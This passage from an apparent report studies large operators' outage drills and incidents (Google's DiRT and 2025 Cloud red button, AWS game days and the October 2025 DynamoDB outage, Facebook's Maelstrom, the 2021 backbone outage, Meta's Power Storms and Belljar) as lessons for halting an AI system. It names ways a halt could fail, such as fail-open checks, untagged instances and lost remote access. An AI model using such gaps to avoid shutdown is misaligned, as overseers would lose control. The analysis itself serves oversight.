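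The engineers stopped the test immediately and tried to undo the change, but the undo failed. They then used a different method, which they had tested before, to restore access to the backup copies. Other staff worked on the faulty software, and some teams reconfigured their services to avoid the database. Everything was working again within an hour.

Experts had reviewed this test thoroughly and believed its scope was small. A plan to revert it existed, but nobody had tried it. Google now requires thorough testing of the undo procedure before any test on that scale. The undo procedure for a halt drill is the restart, so the restart would need the same testing beforehand.

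Another accident came much closer to a global halt. About a year later, Google was testing the software that shuts down small server sites the company no longer needs. Somebody sent two shutdown requests for the same site. On the second request, the software received an empty list of machines and passed it to the machine database, which treated it as "all machines". The software began wiping the disks of every small site of that kind around the world.

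Shutting down and wiping a large number of sites took less than an hour. Engineers disabled their automation to stop the process and sent users to larger sites, which had enough capacity. The first site was rebuilt within three hours of the start and most of the capacity was back within three days, but the last machines took another month or two. An ordinary halt would not erase disks, so these times are a poor guide to how long restarting after one would take. The accident shows that software can stop machines worldwide very quickly, and that a stop command needs a check on how many machines it is about to stop.

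### What Google has published since 2020

*Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected* (Treynor, 2020) explains how DiRT tries to avoid disrupting users. The testers take down parts of production that Google doesn't need at the time. If engineers can't find a solution quickly, the testers end the exercise before demand rises again. Exercises with simulated natural disasters proved useful during the pandemic, when staff could not come to the office.

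Tests run at quiet times can miss the effects of a failure. Krishnan told Claburn that her team once made the network lose data in a test, and nobody noticed because there was hardly any traffic at that hour. The team had to cause a full outage to get any effect. Similarly, a halt drill on idle AI servers might confirm that they switch off but not show what happens to work in progress.

Ward's slides for an emergency management institute, *Large Scale Incident Management at Google* (2023), listed four targets of the tests: software, infrastructure, access controls, and people and workflows. For software, testers may change live settings or start services with known bugs. Ward also described Google's response to a large incident, in which an incident commander sets objectives, an operations lead carries them out, and a communications lead keeps everyone informed. A very large incident may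 have several commanders, with one in overall charge. Neither Treynor nor Ward reported how many tests Google runs or how many services fail them.

Google's most recent commitment to more drills followed a power failure at one of its UK data centres on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a routine generator test six days earlier had found some problems. Staff had disconnected one of the site's two power supplies to allow repairs. When a cable fault cut the other, the generators should have started. But the controller measured the voltage on the wrong side of the disconnected switch, so it detected a healthy supply and never sent the start signal, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

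The generator test found faults, but it did not show whether the unusual arrangement needed for the repairs would work. Work then moved to neighbouring zones and overloaded them. The Apigee X service kept three copies of its data in the region and should have survived, but a misconfiguration had put two of them in the zone that lost power. Google said it was expanding its regular disaster-recovery tests to cover a full loss of power to a cluster, and that site staff now practise the updated emergency procedure twice per shift.

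The incident also gives an idea of what happens when a company halts machines by cutting their power. Power returned to the halls at 8:20 a.m. local time, but customers' virtual machines in the zone did not start coming back until about noon. Many storage devices had stopped mid-operation, and engineers waited for them to recover to avoid losing data.

*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues at Google, recommends a gentler off switch. It advises every team to have a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverses whatever caused the trouble or shuts down what is happening. It also advises teams to practise recovery, including restarting after a full shutdown. In 2016 YouTube engineers tried a risky way of shedding load during an outage, and it set off a cascading failure.

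### The red button of 12 June 2025

Google used such a button worldwide when Google Cloud, which rents out computing services, failed on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, includes a copy of the full incident report that Google published.

Programs send requests to Google's services through interfaces called APIs. A program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. It runs separately in every region and reads its rules from a regional database, but Google copies changes to those rules around the world almost instantly.

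On 29 May Google added a quota check to Service Control. Engineers released it region by region, the usual way to catch a fault before it spreads. The precaution didn't help because the new code ran only when a certain kind of rule appeared, and no such rule existed yet. The code also lacked proper error handling, but it had a red button that could turn off the check.

On 12 June a rule with blank fields entered the database. Within seconds it was in every region, where Service Control tried to read the missing data, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Requests to many Google products failed. The incident report gives these approximate times:

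| Time after the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the problem |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| 25 minutes | The button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and regions began to recover, smaller ones first |
| 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice, late because the status page was down too |
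| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large us-central1 region, in Iowa, had recovered |

The full effect thus came about 38 minutes after engineers had started work, but customers waited longer for service to return. In a preliminary report, Google (2025) stated that every region except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48 p.m. Pacific time, two hours after the start, and that the incident ended at 1:49 p.m. The last product to recover was Vertex AI Online Prediction, through which customers run AI models, at 6:18 p.m., according to the running updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

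The delay in us-central1 came from the restart. After the button removed the cause of the crashes, large numbers of Service Control tasks started at once and overloaded the database table they all used. Service Control also lacked "randomized exponential backoff", which makes each program wait a random and increasing time before retrying. If 1,000 tasks all retry after exactly one second, the database receives 1,000 requests at once, but if they spread their retries randomly over ten seconds, it receives about 100 a second. Without backoff, engineers had to limit the number of new tasks by hand and send some of the traffic to databases that span several regions.

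### What the button shows about a global off switch

The button, an off switch that engineers had built before the emergency, worked in every region of one of the world's largest computer systems. It removed one faulty check and left the rest of Service Control alone.

It was slow, however. Engineers knew the cause after 10 minutes but needed another 30 to turn the check off everywhere. Half of those 30 minutes went on preparation, and Google has not explained what had to be prepared. Such a delay is expensive in an outage and could be much worse in a halt. The chatbot that reveals private conversations gives 900 answers a second, so it would give about 2.2 million more if it ran at full speed for the whole 40 minutes.

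Google's report does not mention whether anyone had tried the button before. Nobody could have seen it stop the faulty check in production, because the check had never run there. Engineers could have tried it in a test copy by adding a suitable rule, confirming that the new check was running and then pressing the button. If they had also tried a rule with blank fields, they would have found the crash two weeks before it affected customers.

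Google had recovered faster from a similar accident years earlier, but it was lucky. *Emergency Response* recounts that an engineer sent a settings change to every location on a Friday, and Google's public services began crashing worldwide. The engineer happened to be watching the company's chat channels, saw the complaints and reversed the change within five minutes. Some colleagues had already gone to secure rooms with backup access to the live system because their normal connections were failing. Google noted that its backup tools worked well but that engineers needed to know them better and test them more often. Google might have to use the same tools to shut down an AI system.

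The faulty rule brought down the whole system because it reached every region in seconds. Google has promised to spread such data gradually in future and check it along the way. An AI off switch could be sent as quickly as the faulty rule, but a halt order that spreads instantly can shut down everything by mistake, and a kill switch at Cloudflare has caused an outage. Spreading the order gradually reduces that risk but leaves some regions running longer. AI developers would have to choose how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other, and they could at least use drills to measure how long a gradual halt takes.

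Another of Google's remedies suits failovers better than halts. The company plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still get through if one of its checks breaks. That is sensible for a quota check, since customers would rather exceed a limit than lose the service. But if an AI developer used such a check to block access to a model during a halt, a fault in the check would restore everyone's access.

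Blocking requests would not stop the computing either. According to Google's preliminary report, machines that customers had already started kept running, as they had in Amazon's 2015 outage.

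## Amazon: game days and the testing tools sold to cloud customers

Amazon was deliberately switching off its own data centres before Google started DiRT and Netflix moved to the cloud. Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter whose official title was Master of Disaster, designed these exercises and called them game days. Other companies later copied the idea. Amazon now also sells testing tools to the companies that rent its computers. Like Netflix, those customers can't switch off an Amazon data centre, so the tools imitate the effects of a failure, though they can't imitate every kind.

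### A firefighter at Amazon

In 2003 and 2004 Amazon's failures were growing along with its websites. In *Learning to Embrace Failure*, a discussion with Krishnan and colleagues published in 2012, Robbins said he saw two ways to respond. The company could spend whatever it took to make its equipment more reliable, or it could accept that equipment fails and choose when to learn from the failures. Amazon's executives quickly agreed to the second. Robbins thought it helped that they were used to running warehouses and that Amazon had just had a few big outages. He said the idea is harder to sell where nothing has gone wrong for a while.

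He learned from the fire service that one exercise is never enough, because crews become competent only by drilling repeatedly. "You cannot learn the lessons of failure without experiencing it," he told a conference, as ITPro Today reported in *Anticipating The Perfect Storm of Impossible Events* (2012).

Preparation for a game day began months ahead with briefings for the whole company. Staff learned how large the failure would be, for example the loss of an entire data centre, but not which data centre or exactly when. They were expected to use the time to find and remove single points of failure, so some of the benefit came before the drill itself.

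On the day, the organizers cut the power to the building and let the systems fail as they would in a real disaster. Staff received alerts and responded as they usually would. For one exercise Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute timetable of an imaginary fire, and the organizers phoned the operations staff with updates, posing as people from the building. Robbins thought it important to say that the fire was imaginary, to avoid frightening people on the edges of the exercise.

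Sometimes the power cut also disabled the monitoring that should have reported it, or a tool that engineers needed for the recovery. Other faults appeared only during the recovery. After leaving Amazon in 2006, Robbins helped companies that had to install software on 1,000 new machines at once and found that their installation system couldn't handle that many.

Robbins said little about how Amazon reviewed its game days, but Krishnan described the review at Google. About 50 people in several countries noted everything that broke, and everyone else filed bug reports, including on procedures that hadn't worked. Sorting about a thousand problems into a list of repairs took a couple of weeks. Krishnan said 80 to 85% were easy to close once the right team knew about them, which would leave 150 to 200 harder ones after each exercise.

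Two of Google's tests revealed problems with recovering from an outage. In one, testers took down a building that housed the system for sending alerts to engineers. When they restored it, engineers received thousands of delayed alerts and could not tell the real ones from those caused by the test. In the other, testers turned off a data centre, and many of its machines would not start again. Engineers took a night and a day to discover that the site had run out of the temporary network addresses that machines request when they start. An AI developer could easily have the same problem when restarting after a halt.

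Robbins gave no figures for how many game days Amazon held, what they cost or how many outages they prevented.

### A power cut to order

AWS Fault Injection Service lets customers cause failures in their own part of the cloud. An engineer first fills in an experiment template. AWS lists its main components, which might look like this for the chatbot:

| Part of the template | Example |
|---|---|
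| Action | Stop instances for 30 minutes |
| Target | Instances tagged "chatbot" in one zone of the Ireland region |
| Stop condition | An alarm that ends the experiment if Ireland's answers fall from 300 a second to below 285 |
| Role | Permission to stop those instances |

The target can also be a fraction of the machines, as in AWS's example of putting extra load on the processors of 10% of the instances with a certain tag. AWS advises beginners to start in a test copy of their system and to write down a prediction first. In one of its examples, failed logins should rise by less than 1% if network delays increase by 10%.

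The stop condition works like the automatic stop in Netflix's ChAP, but it uses an alarm that the customer sets. An experiment stopped by the alarm cannot be resumed. AWS also accepts a template whose stop condition is "none". In a halt drill, the alarm in the example would end the exercise as soon as the halt began to work.

AWS (2023) introduced a ready-made experiment for customers that imitates a power cut in a whole zone. According to its guide, AWS's *AZ Availability*, the experiment keeps the zone's instances off for 30 minutes and prevents new ones from starting there, including any launched by the automatic scaling system. It blocks the network for two minutes, makes databases switch to another zone and, after five minutes, moves traffic away. When the instances restart, one storage volume stops responding for another half hour, to imitate what happens to a very small share of machines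 after a real power cut.

Stopping instances and preventing the system from replacing them is also a large part of a halt. But the experiment affects only resources that the customer has tagged for it, and by default it skips any step for which it finds no target. If the chatbot has 15 instances in the zone and someone forgets to tag five of them, those five keep running and the chatbot appears more resilient than it is. Tags are case-sensitive and easy to get wrong. AWS's own guide spells one of them "APIPauseVolume" in the description and "ApiPauseVolume" in the template. The experiment also cannot stop programs that run on Fargate, an AWS service that runs customers' software without giving them instances to manage.

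### Weekly practice runs

AWS's zonal autoshift feature moves a customer's traffic out of a zone when AWS detects trouble there. Customers who turn it on must also accept regular practice runs, according to AWS's *How zonal autoshift and practice runs work*. About once a week, AWS moves the traffic of each registered resource, such as a load balancer, out of one zone for half an hour and then back. InfoQ (2024) quoted AWS as saying that it never moves traffic out of more than one zone at a time.

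The customer must set at least one alarm that ends the practice run and marks it as failed if the service suffers. AWS's *Best practices when you configure zonal autoshift* says that an application that needs 30 instances should have 15 in each of three zones, so that 30 remain when one zone drops out. If the chatbot's Ireland region has 45 instances and can handle 500 questions a second, losing a zone leaves 30 instances that can handle about 333. That is enough for its usual 300, but not for the 450 it would get if Oregon or Virginia had also failed. Separate zone and region drills can therefore both succeed while relying on the same spare machines.

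Autoshift is free, so the main cost is the 15 extra instances, which bring the total to 50% more than the application needs on a normal day. The weekly practice runs check that the customer still has this extra capacity.

During a practice run, AWS redirects traffic by changing address records, which affects only new connections. Users who are already connected may stay with the old zone, so AWS suggests limiting how long a connection can last, for example to 300 seconds. According to AWS's *When ARC schedules, starts, and ends practice runs*, AWS doesn't retry an interrupted run until the following week. A service with frequent interruptions could go a month without completing one.

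AWS contradicts itself about what the practice runs establish. It says on its product page that continuous automated testing "proves your application can survive AZ [availability zone] loss", but a post on its operations blog says that moving traffic out of a healthy zone does not reveal what the application still needs from that zone. The post is right, because the chatbot could answer from the other two zones while still looking up every user's name in a database in the first. It would then pass every weekly run but fail in a real power cut. Since March 2025, AWS has let customers combine the two tests, with the imitation power cut first and the traffic move five minutes later.

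Microsoft sells a similar service, Azure Chaos Studio. Its newer version, Workspaces, was in public preview in 2026, and Microsoft was aiming for a general release late that year. Customers choose a named outage, such as the loss of a zone or a failure of the login system, instead of assembling it from separate faults. The software searches the part of the account they select and recommends outages that fit what it finds. According to Microsoft's overview, it runs under its own identity, can affect only resources the customer has given it permission to use, and lists the steps it skipped in its report. An AI agent can also run a drill with no person involved. Microsoft notes that AI applications depend on the same databases, networks and login systems as other software, so the existing drills apply to them. Drills for failures specific to AI, such as a model that behaves differently under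 load, are still to come.

### What only the provider can test

Microsoft calls reliability a shared responsibility, in which it looks after the platform and customers look after their own settings and code. This division also determines which parts each of them can test.

| Failure | A customer can test whether | Only the provider can test whether |
|---|---|---|
| A zone loses power | The application carries on in the other zones | The generators start and the zone's machines come back |
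| A database becomes unreachable | The application copes or uses a copy in another region | Engineers can restore access to the database |
| New instances won't start | Enough of them are already running | The system that starts them can recover from an overload |

In the first column of tests, the customer assumes the provider has failed and imitates the effects. The tests in the last column need access to machines and software that customers never see. The two lower rows of that column both mattered on the same night in October 2025.

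### The empty address record

The outage began in AWS's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Like the September 2015 outage, it started with the database DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address system, which returns the addresses of DynamoDB's load balancers. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the database, too many to update by hand.

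AWS's own summary describes the software that does it. One program, the Planner, keeps producing new plans, each of which lists the load balancers and how much traffic they should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run in separate zones and work independently, so that the loss of a zone can't stop the updates. This is how they collided:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then ran into unusually long delays.
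2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address. Its check was out of date by then, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including the one that the first had just put in force. This removed every address from the record.
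5. The deletion also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

The fault could not have happened without the spare Enactors, which were there for reliability. An ordinary failover test would probably have missed it, because if AWS had killed one Enactor, the other two would have carried on and the test would have passed. To find the fault, testers would have had to slow one down at exactly the wrong moment. Three weeks later, AWS (2025) released two experiments that let customers test partial failures such as slowdowns. It said that such failures were more common than complete outages and could be particularly hard to detect.

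Programs that looked up DynamoDB now got no address. Engineers had identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could use those copies throughout, although updates between them and Virginia arrived late. Customers can rehearse switching to those copies. Spare zones in Virginia did not help, because they all used the same regional address.

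### A recovery without a procedure

Repairing the address record did not end the outage, because other systems had gone wrong in the meantime. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers behind AWS customers' instances. It holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking in every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. AWS does not start new instances on a server without a lease.

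At 2:25 a.m. the program began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and the program made no further progress. AWS acknowledged that "this situation had no established operational recovery procedure". Engineers tried several remedies, working cautiously to avoid making things worse. At 4:14 they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the program's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back at 5:28, three hours after the original fault had ended.

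More trouble followed:

| Time on 20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:28 a.m. | New instances could start again, but the system that sends them their network settings had a large backlog |
| 6:52 a.m. | AWS noticed that load balancers were repeatedly removing healthy servers and putting them back, because the health checks included instances still waiting for their settings |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off the automatic failover between zones, which had been removing working capacity |
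| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings were arriving at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | The service that rents out instances was back to normal |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switched automatic failover back on |

Dozens of services that relied on DynamoDB or on new instances also had problems. The AWS support site failed over to another region, as its designers intended, but a system that supplies account information then returned invalid responses that locked out legitimate customers. The site could have bypassed that system if the system had returned no response at all. Netflix had found the same kind of gap in its services, which could handle an error but not an empty list of servers. Customers of Redshift, an AWS database for analysing large amounts of data, could not log in with certain accounts in any region, because a defect made Redshift rely on a system in Virginia. The last Redshift databases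 in Virginia were not restored until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after AWS considered the main event over.

Instances already running stayed up all night, but anyone trying to shut them down could have had trouble. Many customers could not sign in to AWS's management website until 1:25 a.m. Even those who could sign in could have been blocked by the expired leases, because a server needed a new lease before AWS could change the state of its instances, for example by stopping them. A program under the leases that Candea and Fox proposed stops when its lease expires, whereas an AWS instance keeps running when its server's lease expires and becomes harder to control.

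### The tests Amazon promised

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the fault before turning them back on. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to slow incoming work when the queue for network settings grows too long. Its main promise about testing was that it was building tests of DropletWorkflow Manager's recovery, to add to its existing tests of how that part of its cloud coped with large numbers of machines.

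Those tests address the right weakness, since engineers had no instructions for the recovery. How realistic the tests are depends on their scale. The collapse occurred because an enormous number of leases had expired at once, and a system tested with a few hundred servers might recover easily. AWS did not say how many servers it would use, how often it would run the tests, or whether it would run any in production.

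In July 2026 the October outage was still the latest entry on AWS's public list of major incidents. AWS promises to publish a summary when an outage has a broad and significant effect on customers, such as when a large share of requests to a control plane fail. The promise doesn't cover drills, so customers may not learn how the new recovery tests are going unless the recovery fails again.

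## Facebook: taking data centres offline and the outage of October 2021

In 2014 Facebook started deliberately taking whole data centres offline, and its engineers soon learned that bringing one back was harder than taking it down. These drills helped them in October 2021, when a mistaken command disconnected every data centre at once, but they had never rehearsed losing all of them together.

### Hurricane Sandy and Project Storm

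In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy came within 30 miles of Facebook's site in Ashburn, Virginia, and within a few hundred miles of another in Forest City, North Carolina. The storm damaged neither, but Meta (2023) reported that Facebook had only three major data centres at the time and was not prepared to lose any of them. The cables that connected Facebook to the rest of the world met at Ashburn, and Forest City held the primary copies of its MySQL databases.

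Jay Parikh, then Facebook's head of engineering and infrastructure, said the company had enough spare equipment to get through the storm, but that this was "unintended" (AIwire, *Facebook and Natural Disasters*, 2016). Facebook then formed a team of about two dozen technical leaders, called Project Storm (SiliconANGLE, *Meet Project Storm, Facebook's SWAT team for disaster-proofing data centers*, 2016). The team began with small drills in which it drained traffic from data centres, moving it elsewhere in a controlled order. In 2014, after months of planning, it took a whole data centre out of service on a normal working day. Slashdot's *Facebook Engineers Crash Data Centers In Real-World Stress Test* (2016) recounts that a colleague who had coffee with Parikh just before the drill assumed he would call it off, since all the preparation was done.

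Parikh refused to postpone drills for big events, whereas Google prefers to run its tests at quieter times. Facebook ran one drill during a World Cup final and another during a major product launch. *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers* (Sverdlik, 2016) reports his argument that launches happen anyway, and that the only way to find out how the service would cope with losing a data centre during one is to try it.

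Parikh's account of the first big drill changed. Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014) reported that he called it "pretty boring" in September 2014. Two years later he said the first few drills had gone badly and that "all hell broke loose" when the team began draining a large set of systems. The later account is more convincing because he showed a chart of the load on those systems swinging wildly. In both accounts, users noticed nothing.

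The engineers checked that the data behind the chart was right, which meant that the load-balancing software was wrong, so they rebuilt it. They also found that restoring a data centre took much longer than draining it. Parikh compared the job to reassembling an aircraft carrier in a few hours with hundreds of people. Facebook wrote a runbook, a list of every manual and automatic task needed to turn a data centre off or on, and timed each task in every drill.

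Human error also caused trouble. Even the kitchen staff at headquarters knew about upcoming drills from signs on the walls, but the team once forgot to tell the company's other offices, and the traffic problems surprised staff there.

### Whether the power went off in 2014

Parikh said in 2014 that his team had "turned off" tens of megawatts of power for an entire day, but the drill almost certainly redirected traffic without cutting the electricity. SiliconANGLE wrote that the small drills left the power on because cutting it could permanently damage the servers. *Sub-Region Failure* (Gasperetti and Xia, 2019) presented a tool that simulated power cuts "without pulling the plug". The clearest evidence is Meta's statement that before the winter of 2022 it had only disconnected regions (sites with several data-centre buildings) and had never shut down a fully working one.

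The megawatts may simply have been the electricity that servers save when they are lightly loaded. During the October 2021 outage, individual data centres used tens of megawatts less than usual although their servers were still on.

### Maelstrom

Facebook automated its drains with a program called Maelstrom. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) reports that over four years the company had used it in hundreds of drain tests and more than 100 real disasters. The disasters included software faults as well as the loss of data centres. Most were probably software faults, because Facebook lost one or more data centres only a handful of times a year.

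Maelstrom handles four types of traffic differently. The times below come from one representative service of each type.

| Type of traffic | How Maelstrom drains it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless: any server can answer | Sends requests to other data centres, a portion at a time | 10 minutes for a web service |
| Sticky: one machine holds the user's current session | Redirects new sessions, then closes the old ones | 3 minutes and 61 minutes for the two tasks at a messaging service |
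| Replication: copies of data sent between sites | Points readers to other copies, then stops the copying | 3 minutes for a data store |
| Stateful: requests that need the primary copy of some data | Makes a copy elsewhere the new primary | 18 minutes for a data store |

These types depend on each other. If Maelstrom drained a database before the web servers that use it, those servers would send every query to a distant data centre, and pages would load slowly. A Maelstrom runbook is therefore a graph of tasks, in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first must finish before the second starts. The arrows can't form a loop, because then no task in the loop could start. Maelstrom runs tasks at the same time if no chain of arrows connects them.

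The runbook for draining all user traffic from one data centre had 79 tasks, with 109 dependencies between them. Only eight tasks were on the critical path, the chain that determines how long the whole drain takes. The path was that short because engineers had spent four years removing or speeding up whatever delayed other tasks.

Maelstrom also controls the pace. To empty a data centre of web traffic, it might move 20% at a time and pause after each step so that caches elsewhere can fill up. It monitors the health of the other data centres and adjusts the size of each step. If a check before or after a task fails, it stops until a person intervenes, which happens about once in several dozen tests. In a real disaster, operators may override a check, and they review every override afterwards.

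Facebook originally hoped to automate the process completely, but gave up because writing people's judgement into software would have made the program far too complicated.

### One drain, step by step

A messaging service is awkward to drain because each user stays connected to one machine. In an example that Veeraraghavan and colleagues give, Maelstrom works like this:

1. It checks that the service is healthy and that every task that must come first has finished.
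2. At minute 42 of the test, it tells the sites that receive users' requests to send new sessions to other data centres.
3. It waits while people close the app and their sessions end. After about 25 minutes half the sessions are gone.
4. It checks that the number left is below a set limit, so that few users will notice the next step.
5. From minute 75, it restarts the programs that hold the remaining sessions. Those users lose their connection and reconnect to another data centre.
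6. It checks that the sessions have gone and marks the drain as complete.

The order matters because users would reconnect to the same data centre if Maelstrom did step 5 first. A halt would have to stop users from reconnecting anywhere. Maelstrom also spreads out the restarts, because setting up a session takes a lot of computing. Slides by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues (2018) introduce the Forest City data centre and then show a drain like this on 13 September, two days before Hurricane Florence reached North Carolina. Facebook had had about a week's warning.

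### What the drain tests found

Facebook ran several drain tests a week, each on the data centre that had gone longest without one, at different times of day, including peak hours. Every quarter it ran a storm test, in which engineers also stopped data replication and the traffic between services, then used network rules to isolate the site.

The first drain tests involved only web servers and took more than ten hours, with many interruptions, because engineers kept discovering dependencies or causing failures. After a year they added photo sharing and messaging. By 2018 Maelstrom could drain hundreds of services without help. These times come from a real disaster in which Facebook emptied a whole data centre:

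| Traffic | Drain | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Main web service | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| All services | 110 minutes | 2 hours |

Draining the services one after another would have taken 6.3 times as long, or about eleven and a half hours. Restoring is slower because one site has to handle all the returning load while its caches are still empty.

Restoration also caused the two most serious faults the paper reports. In one test, web traffic returned to a data centre while a service that the web servers relied on was still drained. Errors rose in proportion to the web traffic and continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the other service. Engineers added the previously unknown dependency to the runbook and improved error monitoring.

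The second fault appeared after a real network failure. When Facebook switched replication back on, a storage system copied data at more than ten times its normal rate to catch up. This filled the network and delayed responses to users. Facebook now limits how much of the network each service can use. Before Facebook ran regular tests, its disaster tools were often out of date when engineers needed them. Veeraraghavan and colleagues also found that the tests revealed dependencies more reliably than logs or traces of requests.

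Maelstrom was useful even when nobody knew what was wrong. In one incident, a settings change made the search software crash throughout a data centre. Engineers noticed within two minutes and moved the traffic away in seven, but took 20 minutes to find the cause.

All of this depends on having working data centres that can take the traffic. According to Facebook's *Fault tolerance through optimal workload placement*, the company kept one data centre's worth of spare capacity. Veeraraghavan and colleagues explicitly assumed that a disaster would affect only part of Facebook's infrastructure.

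### The outage of 4 October 2021

Three years later that assumption failed. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook (2021) published an account the next day, written by its head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan. It gives this sequence:

1. During routine maintenance, staff ran a command to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that connects Facebook's data centres. The command instead took down every connection in it.
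2. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.
3. Facebook's DNS (address) servers lost contact with the data centres. They took this as a sign of a bad connection and stopped announcing their own addresses to the rest of the internet. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them.
4. Engineers could not get into the data centres remotely, because both the normal network and the backup network for emergencies were down. Many of their repair tools also needed DNS.
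5. Facebook sent people to the data centres. Getting in took time because of the strict security, and the routers were hard to modify even for someone standing in front of them.

Employees were also locked out of their offices, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. Google had found the same kind of problem years earlier in a simulated earthquake.

The third step was a safeguard that backfired. A site that loses its connection is meant to stop announcing itself so that users go to another. When all the sites lost their connections at once, this rule removed Facebook from the internet. Netflix's list of running servers had failed in a similar way in 2012.

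The damage spread beyond Facebook. Billions of devices kept trying to look up the addresses of its services, and Krebs on Security (2021) quoted the head of an internet organisation who saw 40% more stray DNS traffic worldwide. Meta's *Warehouse Disaster Recovery* (2023) put the company's lost advertising revenue in the millions of dollars.

It is still unclear what the command was or why the audit tool let it through. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook declined to add to its account. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a test of the tool would have caught the bug.

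Facebook had stopped completely for users, but its servers were still running and its engineers could not control them remotely. An AI developer that tried to halt a system by cutting its network could likewise leave the system running and lose remote control of it.

### How far the drills helped

After the backbone was repaired, engineers increased the load gradually. If every service had come back at full speed, the surge of requests could have caused new crashes, and the sudden rise in power use could have damaged electrical systems. Janardhan credited the storm drills for the absence of further system-wide failures.

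His claim is plausible. Facebook had spent years restoring data centres in stages with cold caches, and it had seen what happens when a storage system catches up too fast. Still, the only evidence is the company's own account, which gives no restart times or load figures. The drills had also been easier in one important respect, because other data centres kept serving users while engineers restored the one taken offline, whereas in October no data centres were serving users.

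Janardhan also admitted that no storm had ever simulated the loss of the whole backbone. A full live test would have been hard to justify, since it would have taken Facebook offline for everyone. But engineers could have disconnected the normal and backup networks at one drained data centre and asked colleagues to get in and repair it. That would probably have shown how long it takes to get past the security, and perhaps which tools stop working without DNS. The services came back "relatively quickly" once the backbone was up, so most of the six hours probably went on getting into the data centres and repairing the backbone, which the drills had not covered.

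Janardhan thought that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That is a reasonable choice, but a company needs to know how much slower the recovery will be to make it well.

He promised to look for ways to simulate such events. Meta has since disconnected two regions in one test. Its spare capacity would not cover the loss of both, so it switches off less important features to reduce the load. Neither that account nor Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a drill in which the backbone fails.

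### Turning off a whole region

For weeks in the winter of 2022, Meta faced the risk that a European grid operator would ask one of its data centres to cut its electricity use by 50 to 100%. The company responded with exercises it calls Power Storms, in which staff drain a region, stop all the software there, switch off the servers and then start everything again. These come closer to a halt than any other exercises that large operators have described.

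The first version went wrong because Twine, the system Meta uses to start and stop programs across a region's servers, sent out a shutdown signal that its own components also responded to. Twine therefore shut down before it had stopped everything else, and some programs kept running with nothing left to stop them. Meta changed Twine's components to ignore power-related shutdown signals. An AI developer's halt order could fail in the same way if it also stopped the program that carries it out.

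A Power Storm gives staff time to prepare. By June 2026 Meta had added a harsher exercise, cutting the power to an entire region without moving anything away first. Engineers start the drain only after a delay typical of a real incident. Meta began with replicas and regions not yet in service, moved on to the newest and smallest production regions, and finally cut power to large ones that ran storage, data analysis and AI.

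Meta decided beforehand that it would accept brief errors and a limited number of broken server racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to the building or lasting problems outside the region. The exercises so far have mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta is still working towards cutting the power to regions with live user traffic. It has not published how many of these exercises it has run or how long the restarts took.

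### Belljar and restarting from nothing

Circular dependencies can prevent a region from starting from nothing. Nearly every program at Meta needs Twine to start it, and Twine consists of programs that need starting too. If Twine relies on a database that only Twine can start, neither will come back after a full shutdown. Nobody notices this dependency in normal operation because both are already running.

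Meta (2022) described a tool called Belljar that looks for such loops. The team responsible for a service writes a short test, and Belljar runs it as follows:

1. It takes freshly wiped virtual machines and blocks all their network traffic, even between programs on the same machine. Only the basic operating system works.
2. It restores access to a list of things that the team says must be working before its service can recover, such as DNS or a particular storage cluster.
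3. It runs the team's recovery instructions, using the same commands that staff would type in an emergency.
4. It checks whether the service is healthy and reports a pass or a fail.

The test can run on every new version of the service before release. Each pass also produces an up-to-date copy of the recovery instructions, so the written plan continues to match the procedure that works.

Belljar looks for dependencies by breaking everything and testing what the service needs in order to start. The usual method is to break one system at a time and see what else fails, but that could go on forever with thousands of systems, some of which the testers may not know exist.

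Many teams found dependencies they had not known about. A routine upgrade of the Python programming language made some recovery tools rely on obscure services. Permission checks made some emergency tools depend on Facebook's web front end, so engineers could not have used them to repair the website while it was down. Meta delivers its emergency kill switches as settings through a central configuration system that has settings of its own, so it recommends a separate emergency route for delivering the switches.

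A single Belljar test covers only what a service needs directly. Suppose service A needs B, B needs C, and C needs A. Each service passes its test because its team has listed the service it needs as working, but none of the three could start after a full shutdown. Meta combines the lists from many teams to find these loops. Belljar tests also provide little information about what happens when millions of programs start at once, so engineers need a real restart to find out.

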